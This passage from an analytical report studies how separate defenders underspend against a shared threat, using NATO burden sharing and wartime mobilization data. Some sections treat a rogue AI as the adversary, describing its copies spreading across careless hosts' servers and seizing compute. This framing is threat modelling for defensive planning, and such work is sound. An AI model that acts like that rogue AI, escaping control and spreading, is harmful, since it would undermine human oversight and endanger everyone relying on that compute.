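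Companies have instead moved money within existing budgets. Nearly 90% of RH-ISAC's respondents expected to spend more on AI security, largely by taking money from other security work. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports no meaningful effect on total security spending at many of these organisations. This shift increases the effort against one threat without increasing the share of resources mobilized for security, and it can leave older weaknesses less protected.

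Organisations still spend little on AI security. In the 2026 IANS survey, 69% of security chiefs named AI as a priority for new spending, but AI security tools made up only 3% of the average security budget. If security still costs 0.69% of revenue, those tools cost about 0.02% of revenue. Spending on defence against misbehaving AI systems is even lower, because some of the tools use AI to find human intruders.

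## Why defenders who share a threat spend too little

A company that follows the Gordon–Loeb model weighs its security spending against its own expected loss and ignores the losses a breach would cause others. States that face a common enemy have a similar problem. If one defender's spending protects everyone, that defender pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit, so each spends too little.

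A simple model gives the size of the shortfall. Suppose N equal defenders share a total amount of protection G, measured in millions of dollars spent. Each of them gains b·ln(G), where b measures how much it values protection. The natural logarithm, ln, makes every doubling of protection worth the same amount, so returns diminish as they do in the Gordon–Loeb model. A defender that contributes g is left with

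b·ln(G) − g

When total spending is G, an extra dollar from anyone is worth b/G to each defender. A self-interested defender spends more only while b/G is greater than 1, so spending stops at G = b. But the N defenders as a group gain N·b/G from that dollar, so extra spending is worth more to them than it costs until G = N·b. Self-interested defenders therefore spend, together, only 1/N of the best total.

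With b = 10, ten defenders acting in their own interest spend a total of $10 million on protection, or $1 million each if they split the cost equally. The best total for the group is $100 million, or $10 million each. Moving to that level would cost each defender another $9 million and bring it about $23 million in benefits. No defender spends more on its own, because the next dollar would return slightly less than a dollar to whoever pays it. With a hundred defenders, the total stays at $10 million, while the best total for the group rises to $1 billion.

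If one of the ten instead values protection twice as much as the others, so its b is 20, it keeps spending until G = 20. Another dollar is then worth only 50 cents to each of the other nine, so they contribute nothing and the one that values protection most pays for everything. Total spending is still only 18% of the joint optimum, which is now $110 million. That defender's share of the combined benefit is also 18% (20 out of 110), and the two percentages always match in this model.

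The shortfall can be much smaller if the benefit of extra protection falls quickly. Suppose ten self-interested defenders each expect to lose $10 million, and every $1 million that any of them spends removes 63% of each defender's remaining expected loss. Together they would spend $2.3 million, which is half of the $4.6 million that would be best for the group, rather than a tenth.

### Large and small allies

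Olson and Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) used this reasoning to explain why large NATO members spent a bigger share of income on defence than small ones. Its example has two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis has more to protect, so it buys as much defence as it would have bought alone. That is already more than Little Atlantis wants to pay for, so Little Atlantis buys none. The split is less extreme once the model includes income, because free protection leaves an ally with more money, some of which it may spend on its own forces.

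"An Economic Theory of Alliances" (1966) tested the prediction that larger allies spend a larger share of their national product on defence. It ranked 14 NATO members by the size of their economies and by the share each spent in 1964. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. With data for 1960 it was 0.64. Differences in income per person did not explain the correlation. The United States, with the largest economy, spent 9.0%, and Luxembourg, with the smallest, spent 1.7%. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola.

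This supports the direction of the prediction more than its size. In the simplest version of the model, the United States would have paid for everything, but West Germany spent 5.5% and Denmark 3.3%.

Shared depots and pipelines provided a better test, because each member paid an agreed percentage of the cost of any addition. An ally that pays 5% of each extra dollar and receives 5% of the benefit has no reason to stop before spending reaches the level that is best for the whole alliance. For these facilities the pattern reversed, and larger members paid a smaller percentage of their income. Olson and Zeckhauser saw this as evidence that incentives, rather than moral attitudes, determined who paid. But the facilities were all in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, which gave many of the smaller members another reason to contribute.

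Later tests have given less support to the link between an ally's size and its military spending. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, found almost no evidence that rich allies carried the burden of poor ones between 1999 and 2009, but some evidence of it in 2010. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence of free riding by members with a small share of the alliance's GDP. Even a positive correlation between size and spending would not be clear evidence of free riding, because large states often have interests far outside the alliance and would pay for bigger forces anyway.

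Defenders who split the burden evenly can still spend too little. The ten equal defenders in the first example contribute identical amounts, which together reach only a tenth of the optimum. Arce and Sandler (2001) cite earlier work in which NATO allies behaved like self-interested contributors of this kind.

The United States still accounts for 60% of NATO's defence spending but 52% of its GDP, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*. It therefore spends about 1.4 times as large a share of its GDP on defence as the other members combined. The gap has narrowed, and American defence spending fell from 3.71% of GDP in 2014 to about 3.2%, according to The National (2026).

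But the United States no longer has the highest burden. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, lists NATO's 2026 estimates as 5.33% of GDP for Lithuania, 5.11% for Estonia, 4.92% for Latvia and 4.68% for Poland. Teraz.sk's *Päť štátov NATO dá tento rok na obranu 3,5 % HDP* (2026) gives 2.69% for Germany and 2.22% for France. Olson and Zeckhauser allowed that a country on the enemy's border may value defence more. Still, Lithuania's economy is so small that it can hardly be willing to pay more in total for the alliance's protection than the United States would, so if defence were purely a public good, Lithuania would leave the spending to the United States.

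### Private benefits

Lithuania's troops defend Lithuania first, so it has a reason to pay for them whatever its allies do. Todd Sandler and other economists say such spending yields joint products, meaning that it buys both a shared benefit and a private one.

The model can include this. Let a share s of each defender's benefit depend on its own spending, and the rest on everyone's total. If both parts follow the logarithm, N equal defenders reach this fraction of the joint optimum:

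s + (1 − s)/N

If half the benefit is private, ten defenders spend 55% of the optimum instead of 10%, or $55 million rather than $10 million in the worked example. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that mistrust among allies can enlarge their combined forces, because each ally also arms for its own reasons. They added that such allies coordinate less well, which makes the larger forces less efficient.

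How much of this applies to a rogue AI depends on what the defenders buy. A company that secures its own servers keeps much of the benefit, but if it pays investigators to find copies of the AI on other people's servers, most of the benefit goes to others.

### When the least careful defender sets the level

So far, protection has been the sum of what everyone spends. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied to computer systems a distinction that the economist Jack Hirshleifer had drawn in 1983 between three ways in which contributions combine:

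- With total effort, the sum counts, as when many builders strengthen one city wall.
- With weakest-link protection, only the smallest contribution counts, as when attackers climb the wall at its lowest point.
- With a best shot, only the largest contribution counts, as when a city has several walls and the highest one decides the outcome.

In the best-shot case only one defender spends, and Varian found the same shortfall as with total effort. Incentives differ in the weakest-link case because no defender can rely on a neighbour's spending to make up for spending too little. Ten identical defenders with b = 10 would each be willing to spend $10 million, which is also the joint optimum. But they may all end up spending less, because if nine of them stop at $3 million, the tenth gains nothing by spending more than that. Varian considered the best of these outcomes the most likely, since everyone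 prefers it.

Differences between defenders do more damage. Suppose nine of the ten have b = 10 and the tenth has b = 2. The tenth spends $2 million and the others match it, although the joint optimum is $9.2 million each. Moving to the optimum would leave each of the nine about $8 million better off and the tenth about $4.2 million worse off. The nine could compensate the tenth for less than $500,000 each, provided that they could identify it and check what it did with the money.

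Varian showed that if defenders' costs vary, adding members makes a total-effort system more reliable but a weakest-link system less reliable. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds protection very expensive, and a weakest-link system is only as secure as its least protected member.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies defenders who are exposed to each other's carelessness. In its example, two airlines pass luggage to each other without checking it again. Screening its own bags costs an airline 185. An airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in a bag it accepted itself. If the other airline does not screen, there is also a 10% chance of a bomb in a transferred bag. The table shows one airline's expected cost, counting at most one loss.

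| This airline's choice | Other airline screens | Other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | 185 | 285 |
| Does not screen | 200 | 280 |

Each airline does best by doing what the other does. Screening by both would cost each airline 185, but if each expects the other not to screen, neither does, and each bears a cost of 280. This differs from ordinary free riding because an airline that expects the other to screen also wants to screen.

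Computer owners on a shared network have less reason to invest in protection than airlines do, because a bomb explodes only once but one infected computer can infect all the others. With the same probabilities, in a group of ten airlines that don't screen, screening is worth up to 181 to any one of them. Protecting one computer is worth only 77 to its owner on a network of ten unprotected computers, and about 1 on a network of fifty. This value approaches zero as the number of unprotected computers grows.

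The same mechanism can also work in the defenders' favour. Suppose protection costs 150 on the network of ten. The remaining owners will find it worth buying only once seven have it. *Interdependent Security*, which presents Heal and Kunreuther's general model, identifies the smallest group whose protection would lead everyone else to buy it, and shows that this group is also the cheapest to persuade. A regulator might therefore need to compel only some of the owners.

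Tipping depends on the threat being able to reach each defender directly. If a disease spreads only from person to person and everyone else is vaccinated, the last person has no reason to get the vaccine. Owners would have the same motive to free ride if a rogue AI could reach a well-run company only through a careless one.

### Which case fits containment

Containing a rogue AI combines all three cases. One organisation with excellent detection could find the AI and warn everybody, so detection is close to a best shot. Repelling its attacks depends on the total computing power that defenders devote to it. Stopping its spread is closest to the weakest link, because a copy that survives on one careless host's servers could spread again after everyone else has removed theirs.

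A pure weakest-link model is probably too pessimistic, though, because a copy on a single server has only that server's computing power. Arce and Sandler describe an intermediate case, the "weaker link", in which the smallest contributions matter most but do not decide the result alone. If careless hosts own 1% of all compute and the rogue AI cannot get beyond them, it can use at most that 1%. Defenders would then need to know how much compute is on poorly guarded machines, as well as how much everyone spends on average. A high average would give little protection if the rogue AI could use each careless host to break into better-protected ones.

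A dominant state could provide part of the shared defense alone. In the logarithmic model, a state that receives half of the combined benefit would spend half of the optimal total even if nobody else contributed. This works well for detection and computing power but badly for careless hosts in other countries, because the state would have to pay for their protection or compel them to improve it.

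The law could help where courts have authority over the hosts. Varian found that in the weakest-link case, making a party pay for any failure does not generally produce the right level of care. A negligence rule can, because it sets a standard of care and holds liable only those who fall below it. With such a standard, everyone also knows how much care to expect from the others.

### Whether targets close the gap

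States cannot sue each other for careless defence, so alliances set spending targets. NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 on a guideline of 2% of GDP, and its leaders pledged to aim for it in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. According to *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), by the American think tank CSIS, three of 27 members met the guideline in 2014 and seven of 29 did in 2022. The first estimates for 2025 put all 31 members with armed forces at 2% or more, but ICDS reports that revised figures put three of them below it: Czechia at 1.86%, Slovenia at 1.57% and Albania at 1.48%.

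Nearly all members therefore complied only after 11 years and a major war. According to CSIS, real spending by European members and Canada rose by 33% between 2014 and 2022 and by 54% between 2022 and 2025. Annual growth increased from about 3.6% to 15.5%, while the guideline stayed at 2% of GDP. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine explains the acceleration much better than the target does.

The target probably influenced the most reluctant members. ICDS notes that 12 of them only just met the 2% target in 2025. Their spending levels would have varied more if fear of Russia were the only cause, so it seems that many governments spent just enough to comply. For the group as a whole, NATO (2026) reports a rise from 1.4% of combined GDP in 2014 to 2.3% in 2025.

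The 5% pledge of June 2025 is more demanding. Members must spend at least 3.5% of GDP on core defence by 2035, and up to 1.5% can go to a looser category. They must submit annual plans, and NATO will review their progress in 2029. Spain negotiated an exemption. Five members (Greece, Poland and the three Baltic states) expect to reach 3.5% in 2026. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) forecasts that 17 will already reach 1.5% in the looser category, perhaps partly because its limits are vague.

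Czechia shows how weak the enforcement is. The Straits Times' *US envoy raps Czech Republic for lagging on defence spending* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andrej Babiš's government cut planned defence spending for 2026 to 1.7–1.8% of GDP, with Babiš arguing that the country needed the money for infrastructure and hospitals. The American ambassador to NATO called the lack of progress "disappointing". Olson and Zeckhauser would have expected such appeals to fail, because spending little serves a small ally's national interest.

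A threat by the largest ally to withdraw its contribution is hard to believe because, as Olson and Zeckhauser argued, that ally loses most if the common defence weakens. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made a threat of this kind in June 2026, when he said that the United States would make its "annual NATO dues" depend on other members meeting their targets.

They recommended dividing the cost of each additional unit of defence by an agreed formula, as NATO did for its depots. NATO still does this for its common funds, which came to about €4.6 billion in 2025, with the United States paying 14.9%. After more than 75 years, the allies have accepted a binding formula only for these funds, which amount to less than 0.4% of the alliance's total defence spending.

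### Correcting an estimate

A peacetime baseline needs scaling down for free riding only if it comes from defenders who kept most of the benefit of their spending. NATO members' military burdens already reflect any free riding within the alliance, so scaling them down would count it twice. Company security budgets mainly protect the company itself, so a large reduction makes sense when using them to estimate what companies would pay to remove a rogue AI from other people's computers.

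If the starting figure is what a single, unified defender would spend, the worked examples suggest how much of it separate defenders would provide:

| Situation | Protection as a share of the joint optimum |
|---|---|
| Ten equal defenders, fully shared benefit | 10% |
| The same, but extra protection soon adds little | 50% |
| The same as the first row, but half the benefit is private | 55% |
| One defender receives half of a fully shared benefit | 50% |
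| Weakest link, ten identical defenders | up to 100% |
| Weakest link, one of the ten values protection a fifth as much | 22% |

How much of the benefit defenders share can decide the contest. Suppose a unified defender in the 99-to-1 contest would mobilize 2% of its resources. Ten separate defenders would mobilize 1.1% if half the benefit were private, which would leave them slightly ahead of the attacker. If the benefit were fully shared, they would mobilize 0.2% and have only a fifth of the attacker's strength.

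The 10% figure is probably too low for most real groups. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, note that people free ride far less than the standard theory predicts. They found the least free riding in the weakest-link case and the most in the best-shot case. Laboratory subjects are an imperfect substitute for governments, but Luxembourg also spent more than the simplest model predicted, 1.7% in 1964 instead of nothing.

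A correction is clearly too strong if it brings the total below what one large member alone already spends on the same danger. It is also suspect if small members exceed their targets without pressure, as the Baltic states do, because they must be getting a benefit from the spending that the model leaves out.

The correction also shrinks as danger grows. Olson and Zeckhauser argued that in an all-out war a state may put everything it can spare into defence, and so will not cut back when an ally does more. They noted that Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American strength grew. Such allies no longer leave the burden to the largest member, although their combined effort can still be less than would be best for the group. A correction estimated from peacetime alliances should therefore not be applied in full to a wartime peak.

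## How much of national income states have mobilized in war

In the Second World War, the military burdens of five of the six main powers peaked at between 42% and 76% of national income, while Italy's never exceeded 23%. These figures come from the year-by-year comparison in *The economics of World War II* (Harrison 1998).

| Country | Prices | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
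| United States | current | 1% | 2% | 11% | 31% | 42% | 42% |
| United States | constant | 1% | 2% | 11% | 32% | 43% | 45% |
| United Kingdom | current | 15% | 44% | 53% | 52% | 55% | 53% |
| Soviet Union | constant | – | 17% | 28% | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Germany | current | 23% | 40% | 52% | 64% | 70% | – |
| Germany | constant | 23% | 40% | 52% | 63% | 70% | – |
| Italy | current | 8% | 12% | 23% | 22% | 21% | – |
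| Japan | current | 22% | 22% | 27% | 33% | 43% | 76% |

In *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020), Broadberry and Harrison put the share of national income that the major economies mobilized at 30–60% in the First World War and 50–70% in the Second. They judge that both wars reached the limit of what a modern economy of the time could sustain. There is no reliable figure for Germany in 1944, but Harrison thinks its share probably reached three quarters before the economy collapsed.

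### What the percentages measure

Current-price figures use the prices of each year, while constant-price figures value every year's output at the prices of one fixed year. The two can give very different figures for the military burden, the military share of national income. Suppose a country produces $60 billion of war goods and $40 billion of civilian goods at prewar prices. If mass production then halves the price of weapons and shortages double the price of civilian goods, the same output is worth $30 billion and $80 billion. The military burden is then 27% at current prices but still 60% at prewar prices.

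In the Soviet Union, weapons became cheaper and food more expensive, so its burden was far lower at current prices than at prewar prices. For the United States and Germany, the choice of prices makes almost no difference. Nobody has constant-price figures for Japan or Italy, so Japan's 76% could be too high or too low as a measure of real effort. Constant prices are the better guide to how much a defender can field, while current prices reflect how scarce each kind of good had become.

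Harrison's table also uses different denominators: gross national product (GNP) for the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union, GDP for Italy and Japan, and net national expenditure for Britain. GNP and GDP are usually close. A net figure can be much smaller, because it deducts the wear on machines and buildings, and some versions also deduct indirect taxes such as sales taxes. In the wartime United States these two deductions came to more than a fifth of GNP, so spending equal to 42% of GNP was about 54% of what remained.

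B. A. Carroll compared a British peak of 64% of net product with an American peak of 42% of GNP and concluded that Britain had mobilized far more. Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, called the comparison seriously misleading. The denominators differed, and the British figure also included repayments of prewar defence loans.

Another problem was that American supplies to the Allies appeared twice, once as American military spending and again in the recipients' budgets. Harrison therefore calculated two figures for each country, both as percentages of net national product. The first covers the resources a country used in its own war effort, wherever they came from, and the second covers those it financed at home, including what it sent to allies.

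| Country | Peak share used in its own war effort | Peak share financed at home |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% (1943–44) | 54% (1944) |
| United Kingdom | 57% (1943) | 47% (1943–44) |
| Soviet Union | 76% (1943) | 66% (1942) |
| Germany | 76% (1943) | 60% (1943) |

Relative to national income, Britain used more resources for war than the United States did but financed less. Either column can be added up to estimate a coalition's strength, but mixing the two would count some American tanks twice. The Soviet peaks are higher here than in the 1998 table, which uses later estimates and divides by a gross measure of national income.

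### What set the ceiling

A state can't spend its whole income on war, because some workers must produce food, clothing and fuel for the soldiers and weapons makers. Harrison's 1988 article estimates that Britain could sustain about one soldier for every one defence worker and two civilian workers. At that limit, half of all workers would be in uniform or in war industry. Britain's actual share in 1943 was 45%, compared with 54% in the Soviet Union, 38% in Germany and 35% in the United States. Winston Churchill had capped the army at two million in March 1941, which helped to stop the forces from taking too many workers from the factories that supplied them.

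The same percentage can mean very different hardship, depending on what happens to output. American GDP almost doubled between 1938 and 1944 as idle workers and factories came back into use. Although 45% went to the war in 1944, what remained was slightly larger than the entire American economy of 1938. Historians disagree about whether household consumption also grew. Harrison's 1988 article reports that it kept rising, whereas Price Fishback, in the collection edited by Broadberry and Harrison, found that it did not grow.

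Soviet GDP fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942, when Germany overran much of the country. After the military took its 61%, the output left for other uses was less than a third of what it had been in 1940, though tens of millions of Soviet citizens were by then under German occupation. In the same collection, Cormac Ó Gráda notes that the Soviet Union was the only warring power to suffer mass starvation. It could mobilize a larger share of its income than Britain partly because the government let people go hungry.

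Income per head matters because richer people have more to give up. Poverty also makes it hard to move food from farms to soldiers and factory workers. Harrison's comparison of the two world wars describes how this caused several poor economies to collapse after 1914. Armies took young men and horses from the farms, while factories switched from textiles and metal goods to weapons. Peasants who could no longer buy anything useful with their money stopped selling food and ate it themselves. Governments in Russia, Austria-Hungary and Germany made the shortage worse by buying food at low fixed prices. Britain and the United States offered farmers higher prices, which led them to grow more.

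Observers before 1914 wrongly expected that Russia, with its many farmers, could feed itself through a long war and that Britain would quickly starve.

Britain was rich but relied heavily on imported food and fuel, and in 1938 it had fewer people than Japan and a smaller economy than Germany. Its administration could ration what arrived, and its farmers produced more calories. Above all, Britain could keep importing. Net imports equalled 17% of national income in 1940 and around a tenth from 1942, and by 1944 almost 40% of its armaments came from overseas. Sea power kept the shipping routes open, and from 1941 the American Lend-Lease programme supplied goods without requiring immediate payment.

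Italy and Japan also depended on imports, which the Allied blockade cut off. Italy's burden peaked in 1941 and then slipped, even as the war reached Italian soil. Shortages of fuel and materials limited it, as did Italian industry's reliance on craft production, which was poorly suited to mass-producing weapons. Japan's burden rose by only 11 percentage points between 1939 and 1942, then jumped to 76% in a last effort shortly before the economy collapsed.

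Harrison (2023) concludes in *Economic Warfare* that modern economies are resilient under attack and that economic warfare works slowly but powerfully in the end. Japan fits this description, since it lasted for years with restricted supplies.

The Soviet Union's income per head in 1938 was about two thirds of Italy's and slightly below Japan's, yet its military burden reached 61%. It was large and nearly self-sufficient, and it received Allied aid. It also brutally prevented a repeat of what had happened to Russia in the First World War. Stalin had forced the peasants onto collective farms before the Second World War, which gave the state control of the harvest. The state fed the army and war workers first and left the peasants what remained.

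### Distance and planning

Historians used to give two other explanations for the differences between countries. One was that nearby danger may have made people willing to sacrifice more, and the other was that planners may have been better than markets at moving resources into war production. The Soviet Union was closest to the fighting, had the most central planning and mobilized the most. Britain came second in all three, and the United States came third.

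In a 1998 study, Harrison rejected both explanations after adding the other powers. Italy's burden stayed low even with the front line on its own territory. Japan's economy became highly centralized, but its burden rose late and collapse soon followed. The Soviet burden peaked while the administration was in chaos, and order returned only after the war had turned in the Soviets' favor. Germany also mobilized heavily despite a badly coordinated government. In Harrison's view, mobilization depended on the ability to keep farms, factories and transport working together under extreme stress. Detailed controls could help with this but did not guarantee it.

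Harrison's 2004 paper partly revived both older explanations. It analysed fourteen cases from the two wars using a regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors. The outcome was how many percentage points of GDP each government shifted to war in its first full year of fighting. Countries with twice the income per head shifted about 19 points more. Countries an ocean away from the main fighting shifted about 18 points less than their income would predict, and the Soviet Union shifted 32 points more.

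These variables account for more than four fifths of the variation, but there are only fourteen cases. The Soviet Union in the Second World War is the only one with a command economy, in which the state directs production. The 32 points therefore reflect everything unusual about that country, including its size and the scale of the invasion, so the result can't show how much of the difference came from the economic system.

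Kazenkov, Popov and Ermakov, in *That is why Mark Harrison is "right and wrong"*, argue that the political system affected the scale of mobilization less than economic circumstances did, and that the GDP lost to war was often a central factor in raising military production. Lost output raises the military burden because the same spending becomes a larger share of a smaller GDP, but this explains only part of the Soviet increase. If Soviet military spending had stayed constant while GDP fell by a third, the burden would have risen from 17% to about 26%, but it rose to 61%. The shock of the loss may also have pushed the government to mobilize more, and the regression can't separate that from the effect of the political system.

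### When the share decides the outcome

The mobilized share matters most when the two sides have similar total resources. The German and Soviet economies were about the same size in 1938, and Harrison argues that Germany would have won on the eastern front if it had mobilized 60% of its national income and the Soviet Union only 30%. Italy's economy was so much smaller than those of Britain and the United States that the share it mobilized hardly affected the result.

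Multiplying Harrison's GDP estimates for 1942 by the military burdens gives a rough idea of the amounts, in dollars at 1990 prices.

| Country | GDP | Share mobilized | War spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $417 billion | 63% | $263 billion |
| Soviet Union | $274 billion | 61% | $167 billion |
| Soviet Union, if it had mobilized 30% | $274 billion | 30% | $82 billion |
| Italy | $145 billion | 22% | $32 billion |
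| Italy, if it had mobilized 70% | $145 billion | 70% | $102 billion |
| United States and United Kingdom | $1,588 billion | 36% | $566 billion |

If the Soviet Union had spent 30% of its national income on the war, it would have faced an enemy spending more than three times as much. Italy could have tripled its war spending and still spent less than a fifth of what the two western Allies spent.

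In 1942 the Soviet Union devoted 61% of its national income to the war. This was still less than Germany spent in absolute terms, but the Soviet Union produced more weapons. Estimates by the American official Raymond Goldsmith, quoted in Harrison's 1988 article, put Soviet munitions output that year at $11.5 billion, compared with $8.5 billion for Germany. Germany devoted more of its war spending to maintaining a large army and less to equipping it. A state can therefore mobilize a large share of its income without spending it in the most useful way.

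A defender with 99% of all resources resembles the western Allies facing Italy. Mobilizing 60% of its resources instead of 40% would raise its lead over a fully mobilized attacker from about 40:1 to about 59:1, and it would probably win either way. If the attacker had grown to 30% of all resources, the defender would be slightly behind at 40% mobilization but ahead by 1.4:1 at 60%.

### American wars since 1945

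Harrison's 2004 paper suggests that mobilization on the scale of the world wars may be limited to the years from 1914 to 1945. Before then, most people were too poor for governments to tax so heavily, and officials lacked the means to direct a whole economy. The Union's military burden in the American Civil War, for example, peaked at 11.7%. After 1945, nuclear weapons provided devastating force for a few billion dollars, which made mass mobilization less important.

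The American record since then fits this view. The table uses *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (2010) by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which estimates total defence spending and the cost of the war itself in the peak year of each conflict.

| War | Peak year | All defence, share of GDP | The war itself, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 1919 | 14.1% | 13.6% |
| Second World War | 1945 | 37.5% | 35.8% |
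| Korea | 1952 | 13.2% | 4.2% |
| Vietnam | 1968 | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| Persian Gulf | 1991 | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Iraq and Afghanistan | 2008 | 4.3% | 1.2% |

In the two world wars, almost all defence spending went to the war. In the Korean War less than a third did, because the United States was also building up forces elsewhere. The war may well have made voters and Congress more willing to pay for that build-up, so which figure to use depends on the question. The country devoted 13.2% to security as a whole while it was at war, and 4.2% to the fighting in Korea.

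The smaller figures are also less certain. The Defense Department did not calculate the extra cost of a war until Vietnam. CRS estimated the cost of each world war as the increase over average military spending in the three years before it. For Korea, this method would have counted the whole Cold War build-up as a cost of the war, so CRS instead compared wartime spending with a trend line from the years before the war to the years after it. The war costs exclude veterans' benefits, interest on war debt and assistance to allies.

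### Ukraine

Ukraine spent 40% of its GDP on its military in 2025, close to the American peak in the Second World War, so a state can still reach such a share. But Ukraine did not finance all of it. According to SIPRI, it spent $84.1 billion on its military and received $52.2 billion from its partners to support the state budget. The largest part of that support was $37.9 billion in loans that the interest on frozen Russian assets is meant to repay.

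The budget support equals about 25% of Ukraine's GDP. If all of it freed Ukrainian money for the military, Ukraine itself financed military spending of only about 15% of GDP. Harrison (1988) instead deducts net imports, treating them as the real resources a country gets from abroad. *The Economics of Attrition* (Jirsch and Manger, 2026) puts Ukraine's 2025 trade deficit at $39.3 billion. Deducting that gives a share of about 21%. A reasonable estimate of Ukraine's own financial effort is thus 15–21% of GDP, about half the headline figure or less.

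The 40% figure also understates the resources Ukraine fights with, because it excludes weapons donated by other countries.

The war has also raised defence spending as a share of GDP by shrinking Ukraine's economy. Åslund (2025), *Russia and Ukraine are locked in an economic war of attrition*, reports that GDP fell by 29% in 2022. A fall that large turns spending equal to 28% of the old GDP into about 40% of the new one. The economy has since recovered some of the loss, so the effect was smaller in 2025. Estimates of the spending also differ. Jirsch and Manger, who use official budgets, put Ukraine's defence spending in 2024–25 at more than 30% of GDP.

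### Why a state at war may stay below 10%

Russia spent only 7.5% of its GDP on its military in 2025, although it was fighting the same war. One reason is that its economy is about 12 times as large as Ukraine's at market exchange rates. Russia spent an estimated $190 billion, more than twice Ukraine's total. To match that without help, Ukraine would have had to spend about 90% of its GDP.

Jirsch and Manger point out that sanctions have shut Russia out of foreign capital markets, so the government has to borrow for the war from Russian banks, companies and households. The interest rate on its ten-year bonds, after inflation, rose from almost zero in 2021 to more than 7% in 2025. Russia's trade surplus fell from $341 billion in 2022 to $71 billion in 2025. Additional military spending therefore competes more directly with civilian spending and investment.

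This makes a higher burden difficult but not impossible. In 1943, Britain financed military spending of 47% of net national product from domestic resources, and the Soviet Union financed a larger share with a much poorer population. The Russian government has probably spent far less than it could because it does not want to impose such sacrifices. Meduza's *1 418 days later* (2026) argues that the war is existential only for Ukraine, which fits Mack's account of great powers that commit little to distant or limited wars.

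 Russia's figure is also uncertain, because about 79% of its national defence budget is classified.

Israel's military spending was 7.8% of GDP in 2025. That year it fought a 12-day war with Iran and continued operations in Lebanon and Syria, while the fighting in Gaza became less intense. Its spending was 97% higher in real terms than in 2022, the year before the Gaza war began. The United States gave Israel another $3.8 billion in military aid, which SIPRI counts as American spending. Including this aid would raise Israel's share to about 8.4%.

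Algeria fought no major war in the same year but spent 8.8% of GDP on its military, largely because of its tensions with Morocco. A government that only fears a war can therefore spend 7% or 8% of GDP on its military. States seem to spend far more when they expect to lose everything otherwise, or when somebody else helps to pay.

### Peaks that last and peaks that precede collapse

Britain's military burden stayed between 52% and 55% of national income from 1941 to 1944. The United States' burden stayed at 42% for two years, and in Harrison's judgement the country never came close to mobilizing too much. Both countries had secure access to imports and enough civilian production to keep their workers fed.

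The Soviet peak was harder to sustain. Harrison's 1988 article concludes that the country probably could not have kept up its 1942 domestic effort for more than a year. The share of national income that went to the war from domestic resources fell from 66% in 1942 to 58% in 1943, as the government moved resources back into steel, energy and transport. Growing Allied supplies kept the total war effort just as high.

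Germany and Japan mobilized a larger share of national income, and their economies then collapsed. After the Allied landings in France in June 1944, the German army began to conscript armaments workers, which gave it more soldiers but fewer people to equip them. German GDP fell by 29% in 1945 and Japanese GDP by 24%. Bombing, blockade and invasion did much of this damage, so the high burdens were not the only cause. But neither case shows that an economy can spend 70% or more of its income on war for several years.

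For a war that lasts several years, 50–60% of national income is therefore a more realistic ceiling than Japan's 76%. Britain and the Soviet Union relied on outside supplies to reach even that range.

Some of the spending at these peaks produced no defence. In March 1942, American army officers warned that new factories would stand useless for lack of equipment or materials, and that the country would have tanks without guns and planes without bomb sights. In 1917, Germany's interior minister had complained of half-finished and idle munitions plants. The waste contributed to Germany's economic decline, but the United States was rich enough to absorb it.

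Ukraine has had the world's highest military burden for four years in a row, and it rose by another 5.6 percentage points in 2025. Jirsch and Manger expect Ukraine to be able to maintain this level of spending for as long as foreign support continues.

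## The delay between warning and mobilization

American military spending was 2% of national income in 1940, 11% in 1941 and 42% in 1943. An attacker that struck in 1940 would have met only a small part of what the country could eventually field. The mobilization delay starts with the first warning that could have justified spending, given what was known at the time.

The delay has four stages, which can overlap.

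| Stage | What happens | How to date its end | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The people who control resources accept that the threat requires some of them | The first agency or budget request aimed at the threat | An event that doubters cannot explain away, or prior agreement on what counts as a warning |
| Decision | They commit money and restrict other uses | The first large contracts and binding limits on civilian production | Money and legal powers approved in advance, and one official who can settle disputes |
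| Conversion | Factories and workers switch to defence | The last civilian product, or the first military deliveries | Knowledge of what each firm can make, spare workers, and products that armies and civilians both use |
| Expansion | Output grows | The month when output comes close to its peak | Achievable targets and long production runs |

Contracts and limits on civilian production are better evidence than speeches of when a country decided to mobilize, because they take resources away from other uses. In 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt called on industry to prepare to build 50,000 aircraft a year, but according to Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization*, nobody told the officials in charge which types to build or how many of each.

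### American warnings before Pearl Harbor

Threats to the United States grew from the mid-1930s, but both the government and business were divided over how serious they were. In 1939 the US Army had fewer than 200,000 men. On manoeuvres that year and the next, soldiers used broomsticks as rifles and trucks as tanks.

The War Resources Board, the first federal agency to study mobilization, began work in August 1939, shortly before Germany invaded Poland. It endorsed most of a military plan to put a single administrator in charge of the war economy. Roosevelt dissolved the board in November and kept its report secret. The board had no members from labour or farming, and critics called the plan a scheme to drag the country into war. Roosevelt also doubted that Congress would pass the laws the plan required.

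The plan also assumed that mobilization would begin on "M-Day", which the planners treated as the day of a declaration of war because they found it inconceivable that the country would start earlier. It was therefore of little use for the gradual build-up that the United States attempted over the next two years.

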